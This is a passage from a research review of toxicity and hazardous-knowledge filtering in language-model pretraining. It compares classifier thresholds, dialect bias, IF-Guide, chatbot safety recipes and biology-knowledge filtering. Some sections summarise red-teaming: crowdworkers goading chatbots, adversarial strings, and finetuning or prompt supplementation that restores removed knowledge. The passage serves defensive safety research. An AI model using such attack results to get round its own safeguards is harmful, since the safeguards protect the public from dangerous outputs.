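To measure how filtering thresholds affect a model, Welbl and colleagues scored C4 with Perspective, removed documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version. These thresholds are very strict, since only about 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more. They also tried filtering the output with a second classifier, which checked up to four candidate continuations and passed on the first with a very low score, or the least toxic of the four if none scored that low. The table gives the share of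 cases in which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5.

| Filter | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Training data, 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Training data, 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Training data, 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output only | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Training data, 0.05, and output | 22% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

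Filtering the training data clearly reduced toxic generation, and the mildest filter achieved more than half of the reduction on prompted text. But checking the output of a model trained on unfiltered data worked better than discarding 78% of the training data. Combining the two worked best, so cleaner data still helps when there is an output filter. These results come from general web text, so applying them to forum threads is an extrapolation.

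Human raters agreed with Perspective that the filtered models were less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, they judged that most of the continuations Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

### Polite agreement and quoted insults

Filters make further errors on conversations because a reply's meaning often depends on the post before it. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) lists three ways a chatbot's reply can do harm: it can be offensive in itself, agree with something offensive, or give dangerous advice to someone at risk. A classifier that reads only the reply has a fair chance of catching the first kind of harm but very little chance of catching the other two.

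A filter could remove an objection to an insult and keep a reply that endorses it. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective scores replies opposing hate speech as hateful and misses hate that relies on background knowledge. Suppose one person in the boiler thread had answered the insult about people who cannot read a manual with "Exactly, thank you for saying so," and another had repeated the insult to say that nobody should talk to a beginner like that. A classifier with these faults could keep the first reply, which is polite when read alone, and may well remove the second, which contains the hostile words.

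In the threads that Baheti and colleagues collected, Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they replied to and 13% of the inoffensive ones. An automated analysis of five million threads also found that users were about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments. The researchers suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, which leaves sympathisers to write the replies. If so, a model trained on those replies learns little from the people who disapproved. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one, even though DialoGPT's developers had filtered out offensive phrases.

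One remedy is a classifier that reads the whole thread. Baheti and colleagues trained one that detected offensive comments with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a classifier that read each comment alone. Detecting agreement between one comment and the next was much harder. Their best F1 was 0.46, which is too low for a filter that deletes text automatically.

Context may matter less than the classifier's training data, though. Xu, Ju and colleagues tested classifiers on conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. A classifier trained without such conversations scored 60.7 (F1, out of 100). Adding similar conversations to the training data raised the score to 78.3 even when the classifier was given only the latest message, and to 80.8 when it was also given the earlier ones.

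### Dialects and mentions of minorities

The 47,500 harmless threads lost in the worked example would come disproportionately from some speakers and subjects. Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to African-American English and to text that names a minority group. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace this to the labelled examples. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate a group's name with toxicity.

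Welbl and colleagues found that training-data filters pass this bias on to the model. They compared how much each filter raised the loss on different kinds of text. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering made it worse at both, but more so for female actors. Among ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted it better than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). On Twitter, the unfiltered model was already worse at African-American English than at the English typical of white Americans (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Only about 0.07% of C4 is in African-American English, so the model had few examples of it even before filtering.

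The bias also distorts measurements of the finished model's toxicity. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in each dialect as prompts. The unfiltered model produced something Perspective scored as toxic for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. The strictest filter lowered these rates to 22% and 14%, a proportionally larger gap than before. But human raters scored the filtered model's toxicity at 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for the other tweets, a difference well within the margin of error.

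Xu, Pathak and colleagues report larger effects, but they detoxified a finished GPT-2 model by finetuning it or steering its output, rather than by filtering its pretraining data. One steering method, which used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations during generation, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. With another method, they increased the strength and measured the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on white-aligned English, which rose from about three to near 400. No developer would use the strongest setting, because it makes the model useless, but every method they tested widened the gap between the dialects.

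Users would notice this when a chatbot couldn't talk about certain people. Xu, Pathak and colleagues mention Microsoft's Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A developer who deletes abuse to protect a group can end up with a model that avoids discussing the group at all.

### Is Perspective API still available?

Perspective API runs until the end of December 2026, but it stopped accepting access requests in February, so a developer starting a filtering project now needs another classifier.

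Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw had retrained the model from time to time without version numbers, so a threshold of 0.5 meant different things in different years, and the shutdown makes this problem permanent. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts excerpts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking.

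They also note that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, an undocumented limit. If a developer submitted the whole boiler thread as one input, its score would depend mostly on the question and the helpful answer, and the quarrel further down might not affect it at all.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets to preserve part of the old standard. Developers can use these scores to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective, although a replacement that agrees closely would also reproduce Perspective's biases.

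### Removing a thread, a post or a token

Whether a filter scores each comment or the whole thread affects what it removes as much as the threshold does. Suppose a filter drops a thread whenever the classifier flags any comment in it, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless comments. If the errors are independent, a harmless thread of 20 comments has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of being dropped. This rule is most likely to drop long threads, including patient technical discussions. Scoring the thread as a single text can instead miss harmful comments, because one vicious comment among 19 decent ones barely changes the score.

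Removing single posts saves the rest of the thread but leaves gaps in it. If the insult is removed from the boiler thread, the member who says "calm down" appears to be scolding the person who explained the relief valve. Xu, Ju and colleagues' exchange rule avoids this by dropping a reply if either the reply or the conversation before it triggers the classifier. That rule would remove the courteous agreement, but it would also remove every good answer to an insult, so the model would have no examples of how to respond to one.

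A developer can filter at the level of tokens by leaving the insult in the text and excluding it from the loss, as Apertus excludes tokens to prevent memorisation. The insult stays in the context, so the model learns to predict the reply to it but isn't trained to write the insult itself. This looks like the best of the three options for conversation, if the developer can identify the right tokens.

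### Tracing toxicity to training tokens

A classifier judges how a text reads, which isn't quite the same as how the text affects a model. Influence functions estimate the effect directly. For a training example x and a toxic completion c of a prompt p, the influence is

I(x) = −∇log P(c | p)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, which determines how training on x shifts the parameters, and ∇log P(c | p) is the direction of parameter change that makes the toxic completion more likely. H describes the curvature of the loss, and researchers have to approximate it because calculating it exactly takes far too much computation. A high I(x) means that giving x more weight in training would make the toxic completion more likely.

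In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues began by training a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, removing the documents with the most influence on toxic output, and training it again. Removing up to a tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% and made the model noticeably less fluent.

They found two faults in this approach. Influential documents were full of punctuation and common words that had nothing to do with toxicity, and a long document might contain only one bad sentence. IF-Guide, their method, therefore compares toxic with harmless completions and scores each token separately:

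S(xⱼ) = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xⱼ)

where g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients for the two sets of completions. It marks tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents where they are most concentrated, adds the immediately neighbouring tokens, and stops at 2% of the corpus. Training then uses a modified loss:

L = −Σ log P(unmarked tokens) + λ Σ log P(marked tokens)

With λ at 1, as in the experiments, the model is rewarded for predicting ordinary tokens and penalised for predicting marked ones. The penalty goes further than leaving the marked tokens out of the loss, because it teaches the model not to produce them.

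The next table compares the methods on a model with a billion parameters. Each figure is the average toxicity score of the most toxic of 25 continuations. Detoxify scored the continuations for the first column, and a classifier trained on veiled hostility scored them for the second.

| Method | Detoxify score | Veiled toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Word list | 0.458 | 0.450 |
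| Detoxify filter at 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| Preference training | 0.437 | 0.401 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 |

IF-Guide did best on both classifiers, though its output was somewhat less fluent. The second column is a better measure of its advantage because Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the toxic completions that IF-Guide works from and to score the results. On the other classifier, IF-Guide reduced toxicity about 2.2-fold instead of fivefold, which was still much more than the filters did.

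The IF-Guide paper concludes that the model avoids learning toxic concepts, but one of the paper's own tests suggests otherwise. The researchers estimated a direction in the model's activations associated with toxicity, then pushed the activations along it while the model wrote. Pushing one way had no effect, but pushing the other way made the model produce toxic text for every prompt. A model that had never learned such text could hardly do this, so IF-Guide seems to suppress the tendency to produce it while leaving at least some of the knowledge in place. The suppression did make the model harder to attack. Computer-generated strings designed to provoke toxic completions succeeded 22% of the time, compared with roughly 40% for an untreated model and for one with preference training.

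IF-Guide also works on models that have already been trained. Finetuning them on up to 800 million tokens with the same penalty reduced toxicity about as much as using the penalty from the start, with less harm to fluency. This weakens the case for applying it during pretraining. The compute required is manageable. Scoring a billion tokens with a small stand-in model takes 7.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so scoring a corpus the size of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take a thousand such chips about two days. The method has been tested on web pages but not on conversations, where the harmful tokens may be ordinary words such as "exactly".

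### The chatbot recipes of 2020

Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook asked what makes a chatbot safe in conversation, including with people who want it to fail. Their starting point was BlenderBot 1, with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and finetuned on polite conversations between crowdworkers. They compared three main approaches:

- **Cleaning the data** meant removing toxic exchanges or authors from the Reddit corpus before pretraining.
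- **Adding a safety classifier** meant checking the user's message and the bot's reply, and changing the subject if either looked unsafe. The bot would ask whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggest a harmless topic at random.
- **Training safe replies into the model** meant finding the unsafe exchanges in the training data and replacing the reply with the same sort of change of subject. The finished chatbot then needed no separate classifier.

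To get realistic attacks, the researchers paid crowdworkers to goad the bots into saying something offensive, which produced 5,784 conversations. At first the workers used profanity, which classifiers caught easily. After the researchers changed the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects, the bots gave offensive replies more often. For the main safety test, each system answered the same 180 hostile conversations, and three people judged every reply. To measure engagingness, the researchers had other crowdworkers compare two conversations and choose the bot they would rather talk to at length.

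| System | Acceptable replies to hostile users | Preferred to plain BlenderBot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 55.0% | – |
| Reddit model without polite finetuning | 57.2% | 39% |
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 24% |
| Safe replies, trained in from the start | 68.3% | 45% |
| Safe replies, added by finetuning | 75.6% | 46% |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Classifier trained on hostile chats | 94.4% | 47% |
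| The same with a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% |

Only the Reddit model and DialoGPT were significantly less engaging than BlenderBot 1. The safety measures did little to reduce engagement, partly because they rarely interfered. In friendly conversation, the classifier trained on hostile chats made the bot change the subject in 0.3% of replies. A classifier for sensitive topics such as politics and religion, used alone, did so in 8.0%, and users clearly liked that bot less, preferring it 37% of the time. The choice of replacement reply also mattered, as users preferred a version that gave a bland apology only 40% of the time.

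Finetuning BlenderBot 1 on polite conversation did not make it safer than the raw Reddit model against hostile users, although it was much safer in ordinary conversation. This result qualifies the OPT paper's comparison of the same two kinds of model, in which the finetuned one was safer in adversarial conversations too. The *Recipes* test was probably harder for BlenderBot 1 than the OPT test, because all 180 conversations came from attacks on BlenderBot 1 and its variants. In one example, a user said that he made fun of old people because they were gross, and BlenderBot 1 agreed and then talked about playing with its dogs.

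### What cleaning the data achieved

Data cleaning is missing from the table because Xu, Ju and colleagues never tried it against hostile users. It required pretraining a new model each time, so they tested it only on models with 400 million parameters, and used a classifier to score the replies to Reddit conversations. These are the shares of replies flagged as unsafe:

| Pretraining data | Before polite finetuning | After polite finetuning |
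|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.9% | not reported |
| Toxic authors removed | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Toxic exchanges removed | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Safe replies substituted | 0.05% | 13.2% |

The choice of pretraining data made a large difference before finetuning, but after the same finetuning on polite conversation, the models trained with the two filters were about equally safe. The model pretrained with safe replies had looked almost perfectly safe before finetuning, largely because it changed the subject too often. After finetuning, it was less safe than either filtered model. It recovered only when the researchers also added safe replies to the finetuning data, which reduced its rate of unsafe replies to 0.2%.

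Without a figure for the small unfiltered model after polite finetuning, we can't tell how much filtering adds to that finetuning. In the larger models, polite finetuning cut the flagged share from 19.3% to 10.0%. If it had also halved the small unfiltered model's rate, to about 8%, the filtered models' rates would have been only a percentage point or two lower. That is a guess, but it gives little reason to expect that cleaning the Reddit data would have matched the classifier.

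Xu, Ju and colleagues also argued against relying on clean data because people are often abusive to chatbots, and a model that has never seen abuse won't learn how to respond to it. It might even copy the abuse, since their models often repeated what the user had just written. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. DialoGPT provides weak evidence for it. Its developers had removed offensive subforums as well as offensive phrases, and it handled hostile users no better than the unfiltered models did, but it was also smaller and built differently.

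Training safe replies into the model kept it safe on Reddit conversations mainly because it avoided engaging with them, a weakness that the hostile-user scores don't show. When the finetuned version continued these conversations, the classifier flagged only 0.9% of its replies, but 66% of all its replies changed the subject. For the version trained from scratch, 97% did.

### From chatbots to assistants

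Baheti and colleagues tried to reduce how often dialogue models agree with offensive comments by training them further to control the stance of their replies. The best version agreed with offensive comments 19% less often than the baseline and produced 29% fewer offensive replies. These gains are modest compared with those from the safety classifiers in *Recipes*, although the tests were different.

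In 2022, Google finetuned LaMDA on crowdworkers' safety ratings so that the model could both write candidate replies and predict how safe they were. The system then discarded candidates whose predicted safety was too low. Half of LaMDA's pretraining data was dialogue, so Google relied partly on this finetuning and filtering to manage what the model had learned from conversation.

These systems are now outdated. Researchers built them for small talk and tested whether they said anything offensive. Users of current assistants ask for code, medical information and sometimes help with a crime, and changing the subject would be a poor answer to most of these requests. Xu, Ju and colleagues did not study replies to people who talk about harming themselves, which developers now treat as a standard part of safety training. Galetzka and colleagues, whose survey stops at 2022, warn that some of the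 places where researchers used to intervene are no longer equally accessible.

Developers still train safe replies into models, but the replies have changed. NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano teaches the model to refuse or suggest a helpline instead of changing to a random topic. Because this training happens during post-training, it does not depend on finding and replacing every bad exchange in the pretraining corpus.

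## What does a model lose when harmful text is filtered out?

A toxicity filter usually deletes whole documents, so the model also loses whatever it could have learned from the rest of the text. It may then be worse at recognising abuse, or at unrelated tasks. Researchers have measured these effects mainly on web pages and scientific text, so applying their results to forum threads or chat logs is an extrapolation.

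### Filtering at five thresholds

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective to score the documents in C4 and the Pile for toxicity and removed those above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. On C4 they also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06). They trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version.

They finetuned the models before testing them on toxicity identification and on question answering in seven areas, including biomedicine and common sense. They measured toxic generation without finetuning, so those scores describe base models rather than finished assistants. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4. The two toxicity columns show average percentage changes across several tests.

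| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation (lower is better) | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation and reduced toxicity identification by only about 5%, but most of that loss was on the hardest test. Each identification score is the chance, as a percentage, that the model rates a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50. On ToxiGen, the strictest filter lowered the score from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult hate speech, it lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6, a loss of a quarter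 of the model's advantage over guessing.

The smaller losses are hard to tell from noise. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, one beside the toxicity filters and one beside a set of quality filters, and the two differ by 1.9 points on one identification test and 1.6 on another. A loss of one or two points at a single threshold therefore means little. The downward trend is more believable because identification fell at every step on both C4 and the Pile. The strictest filter on the Pile kept 60% of the data and cut toxic generation by 31.1% and identification by 2.7%.

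### Is the cost just missing data?

The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, and Longpre and colleagues concede that question-answering performance may have fallen simply because there was less data. All their models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models got as much training as the unfiltered one, but from a smaller and less varied pool of text.

Their quality filters offer a partial check. These use a classifier that recognises text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and remove the pages that resemble it least. Three of the filtered versions of C4 are about the same size:

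| Removed from C4 | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic pages | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Lowest-quality pages | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Highest-quality pages | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 |

The amount of data removed clearly doesn't determine the result. A quality filter that discarded 54% of C4 raised identification by 1.8% and question answering by 0.7 points. (According to one caption in the paper, quality filtering lowers identification, but most of the scores beneath it rise.) However, low-quality pages include advertisements and repetitive junk, so a model loses little without them. A proper control would remove the same amount of text, either at random or only from harmless text, and Longpre and colleagues report no such run.

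*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests the effect of removing toxic or hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the training corpus, on very small models. Removing them reduced the model's bias considerably and slightly harmed its performance. As a control, removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance by about as much but reduced bias less. At that scale, losing data could account for the whole drop in performance, while the greater fall in bias came from removing toxic text in particular. The comparison doesn't cover how well the models recognise abuse.

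Longpre and colleagues found that the highly toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as the rest and had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones. A toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, competently written prose, which alone might explain the fall in question answering. The inverse filter may have helped because the least toxic 8% of the web is largely lists and boilerplate, but that is a guess. The loss of well-written prose is a weaker explanation for the fall in identification, which was largest on the tests of difficult hate speech.

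All these models are small by current standards. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) studied web-data filters when computing power is plentiful and text is limited, as is increasingly the case for large developers. He argues that filters which help at small scale may eventually perform worse than no filtering. His experiments concern data filtering in general, so they don't show that the toxicity trade-off holds in larger models. If his argument extends to toxicity filters, a strict one would reduce a large model's general ability more than the 1.5-billion-parameter results suggest.

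### Quality filters and toxic output

Quality filtering improved almost everything Longpre and colleagues measured except toxic generation, which rose by between 7.3% and 11.1%. They found little difference in toxicity between the pages that the classifier rated high and low, so the rise is hard to attribute to the classifier favoring text that reads like a book, even though the Pile's books are profane. The inverse quality filter, which removed the best pages, also raised toxic generation by 9.7%. Both filters could have this effect if the most toxic pages were of middling quality, but nobody has shown that they are.

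Some of the increase in toxicity may not be real. The two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ on a test that counts toxic continuations of prompts about gender, race and religion, and the increases are measured against the lower set. Measured against the higher set, they shrink to roughly 3% to 6%. Even so, these results give developers no reason to expect a quality filter to make a model less toxic.

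### Removing a dangerous subject

With weapons or pathogens, a developer wants the model to lose the knowledge itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering can achieve this. They studied biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless enough to study openly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with scientific papers and instruction data added in midtraining.

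Their filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. The strong version removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. In a test that included web pages, this crude rule caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. The weak version filtered pretraining data in the same way, but in midtraining it passed flagged documents to a classifier for a second check and removed only 5.0% of documents.

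The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, leaving out any that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. Guessing gets 25% on both tests. The general score averages tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading.

| 6.9-billion-parameter model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General score |
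|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models fell to about the level of guessing on the second test and lost almost no general ability. The weak filter's higher general score comes mainly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering makes a model more capable. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad academic test, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1.

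Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions *E. coli* once, a document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep the mention. They trained a classifier to mark medical tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then either left the marked tokens out of the loss, as Apertus does with some of its tokens, or also replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

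They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did. They measured the effect on medicine by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model trained with placeholders, this was about one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The placeholder model also fell to around chance on two medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Its scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

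### Does the knowledge stay out?

Anyone who can download a model can also train it further, so a filter is of limited use if a little finetuning restores the knowledge it removed. O'Brien and colleagues finetuned their models on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject. They report that the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers finetuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Finetuning the filtered models on those articles taught them nothing about the subject.

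Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a method that tries to erase medical knowledge from a trained model. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model with placeholders needed 13 times as much finetuning as the erased model to match an unfiltered one. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

The absolute amounts make these ratios less reassuring. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated both kinds of filtering, again on medicine, with models of up to about a billion parameters. After finetuning on 0.10 million tokens, the largest document-filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest token-filtered model needed 0.23 million. These amounts are only a few tokens for every million used in pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood finetuning on about 3,000 times as many tokens as the document-filtered model needed.

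The two results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to predict medical prose, and a model can get much better at that by picking up the vocabulary and style of a few papers. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, such as which mutations appeared in an experiment, which a model has to read somewhere. The unfiltered model that Glarou and Jaggi's attack had to match was also small, so it was easier to match. Filtering seems much better at keeping specific facts out of a model than at keeping the model unfamiliar with a field.

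Glarou and Jaggi's own method filters out medical documents and also takes one training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make those documents harder for the model to predict. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of finetuning, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of pretraining. The method noticeably damaged nearby knowledge, raising the model's loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone. Its loss on medical questions rose by 4.09.

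A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the paper abstract containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both finetuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the cost of good training data may limit attackers more than the cost of computing. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, although a determined government could easily afford that.

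### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that filtering removed, but the kind of filtering matters. Rathi and Radford finetuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests as usual. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

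Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model easily learns to refuse medical questions because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It has seen almost no medical terms in training, so it can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. To test this further, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical text nearly as well for filtered models as for the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which would both look unfamiliar to a filtered model. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch and answer questions about another.

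Toxicity doesn't stand out in this way, because insults consist largely of common words. A filter that removes every hostile exchange leaves those words in thousands of harmless ones. In the boiler thread, "people who cannot read a manual should not own a house" contains only familiar words. To recognise it as an insult, a model must have learned how people use such remarks, and the filter removes the examples it would learn this from.

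### Toxic manner and technical knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, from propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no special facts. They suspect that filtering can durably prevent a model from acquiring the knowledge but not the propensities.

To test the idea, they tried to make two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants from Maini and colleagues (2025) comply with harmful requests. One of the assistants had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It resisted finetuning only slightly better than the other, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that first showed several examples of an assistant complying. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one pair of small models, and the test measured compliance rather than abusive language. The comparison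 also can't separate the effects of filtering for toxicity from those of filtering for harmful instructions, which may differ.

Toxicity filters can work even if the hypothesis is true. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter greatly reduced how often the model was toxic when nobody was trying to provoke it. But the model still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 55% of toxic prompts, down from 85%. Filtering may be enough for a developer who only wants to reduce accidental toxicity, but one who expects hostile users also needs other defences.

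### What this means for a moderation assistant

A moderation assistant has to recognise abuse without producing any. Its output is mostly labels and short explanations, which another classifier can check before anyone reads them, but a lost ability to recognise veiled hatred is hard to restore after pretraining. The evidence therefore favours leaving toxic text in the pretraining data and controlling what the model writes afterwards. Longpre and colleagues also recommend prioritising recognition, and even suggest using inverse filters to improve it. However, their inverse filter improved identification by only 1.4% and raised toxic generation by 15.6%, so not filtering seems a more sensible default.

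Many developers of general-purpose assistants that moderate only occasionally would accept the 0.7 threshold, which cut toxic generation by about 24% with a 1.6% loss in identification. The strictest threshold is harder to justify because most of the extra loss is in identifying difficult hate speech, where moderators most need help.

Filtering may weaken a moderation assistant more than these figures show, because finetuning before the identification tests gave the filtered models a chance to catch up. An assistant that works only from a written policy in its prompt has to rely more on pretraining, and Longpre and colleagues say they can't establish how their results carry over to that setting. Their tests also don't cover polite replies that endorse an insult. A moderator of real threads would need to catch these replies, and a model learns about them from the quarrels that a thread-level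 filter deletes.

Developers can decide separately whether to filter out dangerous technical knowledge, because a model can recognise a slur without knowing how to grow a pathogen. If the assistant must also moderate posts about weapons, the results on medicine suggest that a filtered model could recognise that a post is about pathogens but might not be able to distinguish instructions for growing them from a lecture on vaccines. For that task, the developer could put reference material in the prompt, which filtered models can use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the provider of a hosted service could restrict such material to trusted users.

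## Can toxic conversations make a model easier to make safe?

Toxicity filtering can weaken a model's ability to recognise abuse, so it may also make later safety training less effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its hostility, to fairly clean pretraining data, then measured how easily they could make the resulting models less toxic.

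Li and colleagues started from earlier findings that preference training bypasses whatever produces toxic text inside a model but doesn't erase it, so a small shift in the model's activations or some unrelated finetuning can bring the toxic text back. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had found that further training on selected text made a model less toxic when it wrote unprompted, but that prompts could still elicit toxic text. Li and colleagues suggested that if developers can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they might do better to sharpen it so that later methods can target it more easily.

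### Superposition and entanglement

As a model processes a token, each layer represents it as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as its language or politeness, corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and they call such a property a feature. A space with four dimensions has room for only four directions at right angles to one another, so when a model has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

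A model is harder to edit when the direction that represents toxicity in its activations overlaps with the directions for other features. The cosine between two directions measures this overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the cosine between toxicity and informality were 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity would also push them 0.8 units away from informality, and the model would become more formal as well as more polite.

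Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as the largest overlap it has with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so their product is the cosine of the angle between them. We take the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

With N features in M dimensions, entanglement can't be low for every feature. A result known as the Welch bound gives the minimum:

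√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. There are 144 cosines between the 12 directions, including each direction with itself. Their squares add up to at least N²/M, which is 36, however the directions are arranged. The 12 cosines of a direction with itself contribute 12, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132. Those squares therefore average at least 0.18, and the square root of that is about 0.43. Li and colleagues treat this as the lowest possible average entanglement, but strictly it is a minimum for the root mean square, a kind of average that gives large values more weight.

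Li and colleagues then trained very small models to see how entanglement depends on the data. The training text came from three generators, each of which repeated the same four symbols in a different order. The models had to represent 12 features in an internal space of only four dimensions. They reduced the amount of text from one generator and trained ten models on each mixture.

The features of the rare generator were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell sharply as the generator's share of the data rose. It levelled off near the other features' average of about 0.8, which is almost twice the theoretical minimum. The models were therefore not using the available space efficiently, and the theoretical minimum explains little about the result. The experiment still supports the simpler point that a model represents a feature less distinctly if the feature is rare in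 its training data. Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity is such a feature in a filtered corpus.

### Pretraining on 4chan posts

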